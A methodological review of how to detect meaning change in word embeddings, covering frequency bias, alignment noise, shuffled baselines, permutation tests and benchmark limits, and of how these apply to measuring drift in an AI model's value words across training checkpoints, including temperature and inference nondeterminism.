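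The amount of text per decade may also matter. *Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) used only COHA texts from 1920 to 1970, so that each decade would contain a similar amount. Rettenmeier used all 20 decades. Unless the random batches varied in size as the real decades did, some of the gap could come from uneven amounts of text.

A more general problem with comparing real and shuffled decades is that shuffling removes every difference between them, including differences in topic and in the kinds of books that survive. In Hamilton and colleagues' lists, "romance" appeared to have changed because some fiction books carried advertisements on their covers, and "male" because discussions of gender equality had become more common. Shuffling spreads these advertisements and discussions evenly across the decades, so the difference between real and shuffled text includes both effects,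 though neither is a change of meaning. If rare words are more sensitive to such shifts, the shifts alone could produce a gap like Rettenmeier's.

One argument for the law of conformity is that the original method may be biased against it. In *A Wind of Change*, Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019) tested a version of Word2vec that starts each period's training from the previous period's embeddings, as Hamilton and colleagues had done, and found that its scores had almost no correlation with human judgements of change. They suspect that the method predicts more change for frequent words because training updates them more often. Such a bias would tend to hide the law, so it can't explain why Hamilton and colleagues found it.

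*Words are Malleable* (2017) also found this law in speech from a single period. It compared how Labour and Conservative politicians used words in the British parliament while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, and found that rarer words differed more between the parties. Rare words may vary more between any two groups of speakers, or their embeddings may simply be noisier. Shuffling speeches between the parties would help to separate these explanations.

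Analysts can also collect roughly as many examples of rare words as of common ones, so that the amount of data doesn't depend on a word's frequency. Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Slangvolution*, collecting 200 to 500 tweets per word from each of 2010 and 2020 for 200 words, half of them slang. They computed an embedding for each occurrence and compared the two years. "Duckface", a pose for photographs, became much rarer but changed little in meaning, with a semantic change score of 0.39. "Inclusive" gained a new sense and scored 0.77.

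They then used a causal discovery algorithm, which removes the link between two factors if they are independent when other factors are held fixed. They found no direct effect of frequency or number of senses on semantic change, but with only 200 words, they could have missed a weak effect. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) still calls the relationship between frequency and meaning change a "debated null hypothesis".

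### Noise from alignment

When Word2vec trains separately on two periods, the two sets of embeddings have different orientations, like two maps of one city with different directions at the top. Distances within each map are meaningful, but the same coordinates refer to different places. Analysts therefore rotate one set to match the other before they compare words. If A and B are tables holding the two sets, with one row per word, the usual method finds the rotation Q that minimises

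‖BQ − A‖²

The alignment error is the sum of the squared distances between the two versions of every word. Because a single rotation is applied to the whole vocabulary, it can't fit each word exactly, and the leftover error makes unchanged words look as if they had moved.

*Time-Out* examined an alternative called temporal referencing. The analyst pools the text from all periods and adds a date to each target word, so "computer" becomes "computer_1920" or "computer_1970". Neighbouring words stay undated. One training run then places all the dated versions in the same space, so no rotation is needed. The method assumes the neighbouring words have kept roughly the same meanings.

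The researchers estimated true change by subtracting the average distance in shuffled decades of COHA from the average in the real ones. For Word2vec, replacing alignment with temporal referencing raised this estimate from 0.033 to 0.059. For PPMI, which needs no rotation, temporal referencing raised it only from 0.028 to 0.033. The researchers attributed this small gain to learning the neighbouring words from more text, and concluded that most of Word2vec's larger gain came from avoiding alignment.

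This estimate of true change has the same weakness as Rettenmeier's gap, since it includes changes of topic and genre. In a second experiment, Dubossarsky and colleagues dealt with this by creating change artificially. They distributed a corpus of modern American English at random over seven imaginary periods, so that nothing in it changed over time. They then gave 356 words a new sense by taking sentences that contained another word and replacing that word with the target word. For example, they put "shoulders" in sentences that had contained "horde". They added these sentences in four steps, until the target word occurred twice as often as at the start.

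Each target word had a control word that doubled in frequency in the same way, but only by appearing more often in its ordinary contexts. Any sign of a new meaning in a control word was therefore a false positive.

Seven periods give six comparisons between neighbours. The researchers classified a word as changed if its largest distance fell in one of the middle four, where they had added sentences. By luck alone, a control word would pass as stable in two cases out of six, or 33% of the time. With alignment, Word2vec classified only 37% of the control words correctly, so it wrongly reported change in 63% of them. With temporal referencing it classified 57% correctly. Both versions found most of the real changes:

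| Word2vec | Control words correct | Unrelated new sense found | Related new sense found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With alignment | 37% | 86% | 78% |
| With temporal referencing | 57% | 91% | 78% |

These false positive rates are specific to the rule, which depends only on where the largest distance falls, not on its size. The control words also doubled in frequency, which should roughly halve sampling noise between the first comparison and the last. The largest distance will then often be the first one, which counts as stable under the rule. Dubossarsky and colleagues found this decline with temporal referencing, but alignment noise largely hid it in the aligned models. Some of temporal referencing's advantage therefore came from a frequency effect that happened to favour the right answer.

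Temporal referencing may reduce false positives without being better at ranking real changes. Schlechtweg and colleagues tried a very similar technique on German words whose change in meaning people had rated. Its average correlation with the human ranking of historical change was 0.468, compared with 0.618 for alignment.

### When a shuffled corpus still gives the right answers

Schlechtweg and colleagues also found a case in which shuffling failed as a control. They used two datasets, each with 22 German words. DURel covers historical change between 1750–1799 and 1850–1899, and SURel compares general web text with cooking websites. "Form", for instance, usually means 'shape' but in a recipe tends to mean 'baking tin'. For both datasets, people rated how closely a word's uses in pairs of sentences were related. Their ratings give a ranking of the words by how much their meanings differ.

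The researchers pooled all the sentences containing a target word, shuffled them and divided them between the two corpora again, keeping the word's frequency in each corpus about the same. This should remove almost all the difference in meaning, and with it any agreement between the model's ranking and the human one. The table shows the correlation between the rankings for Word2vec with alignment:

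| Dataset | Original | Shuffled | Shuffled, with about 50 uses per corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURel (periods) | 0.816 | 0.180 | 0.372 |
| SURel (subject areas) | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.576 |

On DURel, shuffling worked as intended. The resulting correlation of 0.180 is weak evidence of any remaining agreement, because unrelated rankings of 22 words typically produce correlations within about 0.2 of zero. On SURel, the model ranked the words as well as before, although shuffling had removed most of the differences in meaning that people had rated. An analyst who saw only the original score of 0.767 would reasonably have concluded that the model was measuring meaning.

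Frequency explains part of this result. The cooking corpus had 0.6 million words after processing, compared with 47 million in the general one, and the words that differed most in meaning tended to be rarer in the cooking corpus. Their embeddings were therefore noisier, and the noise put the words in roughly the right order of difference in meaning. When the researchers cut every word to about 50 uses in each corpus, the correlation fell to 0.576, still well above what chance would usually produce.

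Schlechtweg and colleagues suggest two further causes. Random shuffling may leave small differences in meaning between the two sets, and these would tend to be larger for words whose meanings differed a lot before shuffling. Also, when a word has a single, different sense in each set, shuffling puts both senses in both sets, and mixed sets are more variable.

A calculation with averaged embeddings shows how this variability can preserve a ranking. Suppose each use has an embedding of length 1, and the average for any single sense has a squared length of 0.6. A word with only one sense then has a total variance of 0.4, and two samples of 50 uses will be about 0.013 apart. Suppose another word has a different sense in each corpus, and the dot product of the two senses' averages is 0.2. After shuffling, both sets contain the two senses in equal parts. The squared length of their shared average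 is (0.6 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4, so the total variance is 0.6 and two samples of 50 uses will be about 0.029 apart.

The word that really differed still has more than twice the distance of the stable one, even though both of its sets now have the same mixture of senses. Its noise floor is higher because it had two senses before the shuffle. A shuffled corpus can therefore show how large distances are when the periods don't differ, but a ranking that persists after shuffling may still partly reflect the original change.

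Shuffling can also make the noise floor look too low. In the "fairness" example, suppose the word occurs 500 times at round 0 and only 10 times at round 5, in the same number of answers each time. If the analyst reassigns whole answers to the two rounds at random, each side will have about 255 uses. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the expected distance is then 0.006, whereas the expected distance between 500 uses and 10 uses of an unchanged word is 0.069. The analyst would therefore mistake a change in frequency for a change in meaning. Keeping the original number of uses on each side, as Schlechtweg and colleagues approximately did, avoids this error.

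Artificial datasets need similar precautions. *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020) describes a way to create known amounts of change by dividing sentences according to which sense of a word they use. The procedure produces larger changes in words with more senses, and words that change strongly also show particular patterns of frequency. A method could therefore score well by responding only to these properties. The paper recommends reporting how well frequency and number of senses alone predict the changes, and crediting a method only for improving on those predictions.

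### Scrambling the words within texts

Shuffling moves whole texts or sentences between periods and leaves the words inside them in order. "Wage" still occurs near "fair", so embeddings trained on the shuffled corpus still capture meaning. Scrambling the word order destroys these patterns. Each word keeps its frequency, but its neighbours are random, so anything systematic in the embeddings must come from frequency or from the training method.

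Valentini and colleagues found a link between similarity and frequency in scrambled Wikipedia text under all 78 combinations of settings they tried for Word2vec, GloVe and fastText. The link also appeared when they replaced cosine similarity with a measure based on Euclidean distance.

In Word2vec, the link between embeddings and word frequency developed during training. After one pass through the text, the embeddings of rare words had probably moved little from their starting positions. Training updated frequent words more often and with more varied neighbours. By the last pass, the two directions in which the embeddings varied most were both closely related to frequency.

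A word that becomes rarer could therefore move in a separately trained set of embeddings even if its contexts stay the same. Fully shuffled decades can't reveal this problem, because they give each word about the same frequency in every decade. A better test changes only the frequency of one word. *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) describes simulations of this type, which compare a word with a copy of itself at a different frequency. If the measured similarity changes with the difference in frequency, the method must be biased, because both versions are the same word.

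Scrambled text is less suitable for estimating the noise floor of a single word such as "fairness". In real text, the word's uses cluster in a few subjects and phrases, and how varied they are determines how far apart two samples will be. Scrambling replaces these contexts with random neighbouring words. Current language models also compute embeddings from whole sentences, so scrambled answers would give them input unlike anything in the real comparison. For rounds 0 and 5, the analyst should therefore leave each answer intact and shuffle the answers between rounds, keeping the number of uses in each round the same.

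## Testing one word at a time, and checking against human judgement

Shuffling a whole corpus gives the range of scores to expect when no word has changed. To test whether one word has changed, an analyst can shuffle only that word's uses and compare the result with the judgement of people who have read the sentences.

### How a permutation test works

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested words from an online forum for supporters of Liverpool Football Club, comparing posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017. They computed the embeddings with BERT, a language model that they first fine-tuned on the posts from both periods together. The test has four steps:

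1. Average the word's embeddings within each period and measure the cosine distance between the two averages.
2. Pool all the uses and reassign the period labels at random, keeping the number of uses in each period the same.
3. Measure the distance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one.

"Shovel" occurs 5 times in the earlier posts and 35 times in the later ones, and the distance between its averages is 0.104. There are 658,008 ways to choose which 5 of the 40 uses get the early label, so the researchers drew reassignments at random instead of trying them all. The distance was at least 0.104 in 2.12% of the random reassignments, which gives a p-value of 0.0212.

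Every reshuffled distance compares 5 uses with 35, just like the real one. The test therefore measures the noise floor for each word at its own frequency, so the analyst needs no formula for the frequency effect. Very rare words remain a problem. If a word occurs once in the first period and 49 times in the second, there are only 50 possible relabellings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.02 however much the word has changed.

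The test assumes that all labellings are equally likely if nothing has changed. This assumption fails when many uses come from one text. *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2022) scored 690 words across five decades of COHA. The highest score went to "banish" between the 1980s and the 1990s, because the corpus includes almost all of a 1996 novel with a character called Banish. Shuffling single sentences would scatter the novel over both decades, so the real distance would look far too large to be chance. Shuffling whole texts would keep the novel in one piece, so the reshuffled distances would be large too. For the same reason, answers from rounds 0 and 5 need to be shuffled whole.

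A difference in variance between the periods also distorts the result. Suppose a word's true average embedding is the same in both periods, but its 5 early uses are drawn from a distribution with twice the variance of its 35 later ones. Taking the later variance as 1, the expected squared distance between the two sample averages is 2/5 + 1/35, or about 0.43. Shuffling mixes the early and later uses, which lowers the expected value to about 0.26. The observed distance will therefore tend to look significant even though the true average has not changed.

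### Correcting for many words

Liu and colleagues tested 97 words from the forum. If none had changed, a 5% risk on each would still produce about five false positives. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words declared changed. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

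P₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) α

where α is the rate the analyst will accept, usually 5%. The k words with the smallest p-values then count as changed. Suppose an analyst tests twenty value words, and five of them have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off (rank/20 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0125 |

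The third-ranked word is the last to meet its cut-off, so the first three words count as changed, even though the second missed its cut-off. Without the correction, all five words would have counted as changed.

Another way to apply the procedure is to multiply each p-value by m/k and compare the result with 0.05. For "shovel" this gives 0.0605, which is consistent with its original p-value of 0.0212 being the 34th smallest of the 97 (0.0212 × 97 / 34). The change in "shovel" is therefore no longer significant after correction.

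As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure assumes that the tests are independent, but words are not used independently of each other. "Fairness", "justice" and "equality" often occur in the same answers, so one unusual batch can make all three appear to have changed meaning.

### Planted changes

To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers needed to know which words had changed. They drew two random samples of sentences from the 2017 posts, so that any difference between them was noise. They then planted 500 changes in the second sample, much as *Time-Out* had done, by replacing one word with another in copied sentences. They did this ten times, with a vocabulary of about 31,000 words.

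For comparison, they also ranked words by distance alone after leaving out rare ones. They could choose the best-performing frequency cut-off, between 19 and 25 uses, only because they already knew which words had really changed. The corrected permutation test selected 177 to 189 words per run. Precision is the share of selected words that had really changed. Among the first 177 words, the corrected test's precision was never below 0.96, while the lowest precision with the frequency cut-off was 0.86. Without correction, the permutation test's precision averaged only 0.71 among its ten highest-ranked words.

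The corrected test also missed more than 60% of the planted changes, since it never selected more than 189 words. Some of those changes added only one sentence, and no method could have found them.

### Words that forum members had judged

The 97 words come from *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (Del Tredici, Fernández and Boleda, 2018), for which 26 members of the forum judged whether the words had changed meaning. Members saw about five sentences from each period, and each word received about nine judgements. For 40 of the words, nobody saw a change.

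The corrected test flagged five of these 40 words as changed, and the uncorrected test flagged eight. At the 5% level, chance alone should flag about two unchanged words in 40. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be flagged less than once in a thousand tries. Posts from one discussion are not independent, which may explain part of the excess. Some of the eight words were probably also used differently in 2017, in a way that readers did not count as a change of meaning.

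"Shovel" is a false negative. Supporters had begun to describe the team as a train and to greet newcomers with a shovel for the coal, and most of the members who judged the word saw a change. Liu and colleagues attribute its distance to random variation. The word had only five early uses, which was too little data for the test to confirm the change.

### The same meaning in a new context

A permutation test can rule out chance as the explanation for a difference in use, but the difference may still come from the topic or the people and events under discussion. Del Tredici and colleagues found several words that kept their meanings while their contexts changed. In 2017 the forum's members used "stubborn" almost only for one coach, "entourage" for the companions of one star player, and "independence" for events in Catalonia.

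Liu and colleagues argue that chance is a simpler explanation, because the distance for "independence" was not significant. The two explanations could both be true. The posts are clearly about Catalonia, and with more posts the same shift of reference would probably have been significant.

Many similar errors occur with other corpora. Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery*, describe the German word "Angriffswaffe" ('offensive weapon'), which referred to swords and spears in older texts and to nuclear arms in newer ones. Both of their methods classified the word as changed, although its meaning was the same in both periods. Similarly, a language model could switch from illustrating "harm" with broken bones to illustrating it with leaked passwords without changing its concept of harm.

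*Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* uses a method whose errors are easier to trace. It lists the words that fill each grammatical slot around a target word, such as the adjectives that describe it or the verbs that take it as their object, and scores how much each list differs between two periods, from 0 to 1. The English noun "face" scored high overall mainly because of a few fixed expressions, including "face value", "face cream" and "face lift". For the Swedish "kokärt", a pea for boiling, every slot scored high because the word's contexts had changed, although its meaning was stable. "Tree" came to be used less in phrases about size and more in phrases about location, such as the trees of a yard. Its two affected slots scored only 0.52 and 0.53, just above the method's threshold of 0.5, and the method correctly ranked it among the stable words. With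 enough text, a permutation test would probably flag "tree" as well.

None of the ten highest-scoring words in the study by Kutuzov and colleagues was a textbook case of semantic change. The score for "indirectly" rose because of 27 sentences about shareholdings, apparently from one long magazine article. The score for "mg" rose because recipes began to list "mg cholesterol", a phrase that occurs 128 times in the 1990s and never before. The score for "neutral" rose with the phrase "gender neutral", and the researchers leave open whether that is a new sense or a new context. They conclude that without outside evidence such as dictionaries, methods based on context can't reliably distinguish a change in meaning from a change in the texts.

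The variety of a word's contexts may help identify false positives. Del Tredici and colleagues expected a word with a new meaning to occur in a wider range of contexts than a word tied to one person or event. In the 2017 posts, the average distance between a word's contexts correlated with the members' judgements at 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the distance between periods. The researchers thought of this measure after inspecting errors in the same 97 words, so it still needs testing on other data.

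Very varied contexts also cause false positives. "Progressive" had a high score of 0.782 between the 1990s and the 2000s, but its three earlier scores were almost as high, between 0.778 and 0.781. Part of the score was the average distance between every use in one decade and every use in the next, which doesn't shrink towards zero with more text. In the earlier example, where the embeddings have length 1 and their mean has squared length 0.4, this average stays at 0.6 for an unchanged word. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest comparing random subsets of a single decade. If these are as far apart as two different decades, the score reflects the variety of the word's uses and isn't evidence of change.

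### Searching a whole vocabulary

Researchers usually evaluate their methods on short lists in which changed and unchanged words are roughly balanced. In practice they often want to search an entire vocabulary, where changes are much rarer. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, ran such searches and asked people to check the 15 highest-ranked words from each method, leaving out names and very rare or very common words. They used the Liverpool posts and a corpus that compares English from the 19th and 20th centuries. This table gives the number of real changes among the 15 for averaged BERT embeddings:

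| Method | Liverpool forum | Historical English |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 3 | 14 |
| With permutation tests | 8 | 11 |
| With tests and correction | 6 | 13 |

On the forum, most methods found fewer than eight real changes in their top 15 words. On the historical corpus, most of the top words had really changed, probably in part because words have more time to change over a century than over a few years.

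Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, cite this work as evidence that whole-vocabulary searches turn up topical variation. Umarova and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting only that varied contexts may explain the false positives, and they did not sort the errors by cause. The rise from three to eight with permutation tests suggests that chance was also an important cause on the forum, since the tests remove only chance results, but lists of 15 words are too short to settle this. The tests also removed four of the 15 forum words that people had rated as most changed.

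More text can make the problem worse. In *Detecting Subtle Sense Shift with Polysemy-Aware Trends*, Herman and Rychlý (2026) searched two years of web pages for word senses that were becoming more or less common, and kept only trends with a p-value below 0.0001. A linguist judged that about half of the top Czech candidates might interest dictionary makers, but only about a quarter of the English ones. The English corpus was about eleven times larger and contained more spam. Some of its statistically significant trends had nothing to do with a new meaning. For example, "fertilizer" was rising in stock-market news, and "signup" was rising in pages about fantasy football that earlier versions of the corpus had not covered.

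There is some evidence that the searches do better than random selection. Kurtyigit and colleagues had annotators check German words that two methods had marked as changed. The annotators confirmed a change in 18 of 27 words for one method and 17 of 30 for the other, compared with 10 of 30 words chosen at random.

### The limits of the benchmark

All these figures depend on human labels. The most influential set comes from SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition that drew 186 submissions from 33 teams. Annotators judged how closely pairs of uses of a word were related, and a clustering program then grouped the uses into senses. A word counted as changed if it had gained or lost a sense, and its degree of change depended on how much the mix of its senses had shifted.

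The English list has only 37 words. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, calculated what this means for a system whose ranking correlates with the human one at r = 0.5. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.5 and n = 37, z is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.171. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.71, so the system could be close to useless or very good. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 220 words. For yes-or-no decisions, the margin of error on 37 words is about 16 percentage points. Two systems tested on the same words share some of the same sampling error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

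The labels contain errors. Agreement between annotators was moderate, from about 0.52 for English to 0.60 for German, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the English data, a program had marked "landing" in "without landing" as the noun "land". Phan-Tat and colleagues also think the annotators missed a change in the German "Seminar", from a university department to a course. In its work on dependency profiles, the same research group had to count this word as a false positive because it is officially labelled stable. Some reported false positives may therefore be real changes that the annotators missed.

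Good scores on the benchmark may not reflect sensitivity to meaning. The organisers tried to balance word frequencies, but the scores of some submitted systems still correlated with frequency measures at above 0.8.

### Other ways to measure distance

Because averages can hide a change in some of a word's uses, Goworek and Dubossarsky tested two alternatives on benchmarks in seven languages. The first matches each use to the most similar use in the other period and averages the distances. The second does the same but matches each use only once. With embeddings from general multilingual models, both had an average correlation of about 0.40 with human scores, compared with about 0.35 for the two standard measures. With a model trained specifically to distinguish word senses, one-to-one matching on compressed embeddings had the highest correlation, 0.694, compared with 0.635 and 0.643 for the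 standard measures. No measure was best under all conditions. The benchmarks again used selected words, so we can't estimate a false positive rate for a full vocabulary from these results.

The two alternatives would behave differently on "fairness". In the earlier example, the share of uses about pay rose from half to nine-tenths, which moved the averages 0.16 apart. With free matching, every use about pay at round 5 can be matched to a similar one at round 0, so the score would hardly rise and the false positive would disappear. But if the share of uses in which "fair" means proportional to work rose from half to nine-tenths, free matching would miss a real change in the concept for the same reason. The one-to-one matching score would rise in both cases. Free matching also still needs a baseline from shuffling, because its score depends on word frequency: the closest match gets closer when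 there are more uses to choose from.

### What carries over to value words

The permutation test and the correction for testing many words apply to "fairness" and "harm" as they do to "shovel", as long as the analyst shuffles whole answers. Reading the sentences behind a high score is also still useful. Scarcity of text matters less, because a checkpoint can always generate more, but with enough text even a slight drift in topic will be statistically significant. The analyst can control for topic by prompting both checkpoints with the same questions, which is impossible with historical texts.

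Human labels are harder to transfer. The benchmarks record whether a word has gained or lost a sense, and a dictionary could easily put equal shares and proportional shares under a single sense of "fair". Annotators using the same scheme might then label a model's concept of fairness as stable after it had moved from one to the other. To detect the shift, they would have to judge the model's answers about particular cases, such as unequal pay for unequal work. But people disagree about such cases, and annotators may mistake an answer they dislike for a change in meaning.

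There may be no dataset in which people have labelled value concepts as changed or stable between versions of a model. *BACH-V* (2026) provides a related dataset on ten concepts, including equality and integrity. GPT-4o wrote the texts and scored each word-piece from 0 to 6 for relevance to the concept. Because these scores come from a model and measure relevance, not change, they can't show whether a method detects change correctly.

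Even a good human-labelled set would be small, because there are few common value words. With twenty words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. If a method flagged none of twenty concepts known to be stable, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

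## Sampling the same checkpoint twice

A checkpoint can always generate more text, so an analyst can take two independent samples from round 0, compare them as if they came from different rounds, and measure how large a difference appears when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan included this test, called a same-checkpoint baseline or null test, in a study of drift. The baseline is fair only if its two samples differ in the same incidental ways as the samples from rounds 0 and 5.

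### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a checkpoint is completing the sentence "A fair division is one that is…" and has only three options: "equal" with a score of 2, "proportional" with 1 and "needs-based" with 0.

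| Temperature | "equal" | "proportional" | "needs-based" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, and lowering it makes the most likely answer more frequent. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Taking too few samples at a fixed temperature can make an unchanged model appear to have changed. With 20 completions per batch at temperature 1, the share of completions that answer "equal" will typically differ by about 15 percentage points between two batches from the same checkpoint. With 2,000 per batch, the typical difference falls to 1.5 points.

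The other error is to run the two checkpoints at different temperatures. If round 0 runs at 0.5 and round 5 at 1, the share of "equal" answers falls from 87% to 67% even though every score is the same. Taking more samples makes the analyst more confident in this 20-point gap.

Setting the temperature to 0 for both rounds to avoid both errors would change what the analyst is measuring. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In an example adapted from Miller, a checkpoint judges many pay arrangements, and its probability of answering "fair" is spread evenly from one third to 1 across them. At temperature 1, it answers "fair" 67% of the time. At temperature 0, it answers "fair" whenever that probability is above one half, which is 75% of the time.

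Greedy decoding also distorts the size of real changes. If the probability of "fair" in one case falls from 90% to 55%, the greedy answer stays the same, but if it falls from 51% to 49%, the answer flips.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

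Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the resulting variation to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, so the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many people instead attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but a model's calculations are usually repeatable when the whole batch of requests is the same.

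The company's researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

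Rounding only matters when two tokens are nearly tied, but one swap can change everything that follows. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Yuan, Li and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups. With a 32-bit format, it didn't vary. AIME has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was 1.04 points.

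The same-checkpoint baseline can underestimate noise. If an analyst runs round 0 twice at temperature 0 on one machine with a fixed batch size, the two samples may be identical, giving a noise floor of zero. If round 5 then runs on a different machine, any differences caused by rounding will look like effects of training. Sending requests to both checkpoints in random order, on the same type of hardware and over the same period, avoids this problem.

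Deterministic software can help reproduce a result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that gives repeatable answers even above temperature 0 by fixing the random seed for each request. This mode slows the server by 34% on average. Repeating one seed only reproduces one sample, so the analyst still needs many different seeds to estimate the noise floor.

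### How much one model's answers vary

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The prompts asked for summaries, advice, descriptions in a given style, and texts under light or strict constraints. Each prompt ran 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.7. The table shows the number of distinct answers as a share of all runs, and the average word overlap between pairs of answers. Word overlap is the number of different words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either.

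| Model | Temperature | Distinct answers | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 24% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 99% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 99% | 0.47 |

The first figure, 24% of 30 runs, means that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven distinct answers. One of them could account for most of the runs, so the figure doesn't show that the output differed about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson interprets it. The Llama figures are puzzling because that model ran one request at a time on a single processor with fixed seeds, which should have made its answers repeatable. The seeds may not have controlled the sampling as intended.

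The study measured word overlap, which can be zero even when two answers mean the same thing, as with "Both should be paid the same" and "They deserve equal wages." An overlap of about 0.5 at temperature 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the models' views or concepts varied. It does show that an analyst who compares single answers from rounds 0 and 5 at this temperature should expect different wording almost every time.

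Nicholson also fed each answer back into the next prompt. At temperature 0.7, this raised the word overlap to 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.63 for Llama. An analyst who collected all the baseline answers in one continuing conversation would therefore probably underestimate the noise floor.

Using another language model as the judge adds further noise. In a test reported in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended levels of sycophancy at all three temperatures.

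Collecting more answers reduces this kind of noise, but not an error that all the scores share. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) for scores on safety and ideology. The usual standard errors, which ignore factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Larger samples make this underestimate worse because they reduce the reported error but not the shared error.

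### Pairing and clustering

Asking both checkpoints the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but it is easy to overstate that precision when each question is asked several times. In 2024, Miller brought the standard methods for handling both effects, pairing and clustering, to language model evaluation. Pairing means taking the difference between the checkpoints on each question and then averaging the differences. Clustering means treating related scores, such as those for repeated answers to one question, as a group instead of as independent observations.

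Suppose an analyst asks a checkpoint whether each of n arrangements is fair, K times each. The variance of the overall share of "fair" answers is

(V + S/K) / n

where V is the variance between questions and S is the average variance between answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a given answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes V = 1/12 and S = 1/6. With 50 questions and ten answers to each, the variance is 0.002.

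Now suppose the analyst compares two such samples and the checkpoint hasn't changed:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers per sample treated as independent | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Different questions in each sample, with clustering | 6.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Same questions in both samples, with pairing and clustering | 2.6 points | 5.1 points |

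If the two samples used different questions, the threshold in the first row would produce a false positive about a third of the time. If they used the same questions, pairing removes the variance between questions, so the analyst can detect a change less than half the size required in the second row.

Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Kaplan similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for making such comparisons.

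*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much these methods help in practice. On a test of 164 programming questions, two typical models with accuracy around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging over several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because, in most of the paired comparisons, the noise between answers to the same question was larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

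Wang also points out that rerunning a fixed set of questions measures only the noise between answers. The same-checkpoint baseline therefore shows how much the answers to these 50 questions vary by chance, but not whether another 50 questions about fairness would show the same shift. To generalise to other questions, the analyst also needs to know how much the difference between rounds varies from one question to another.

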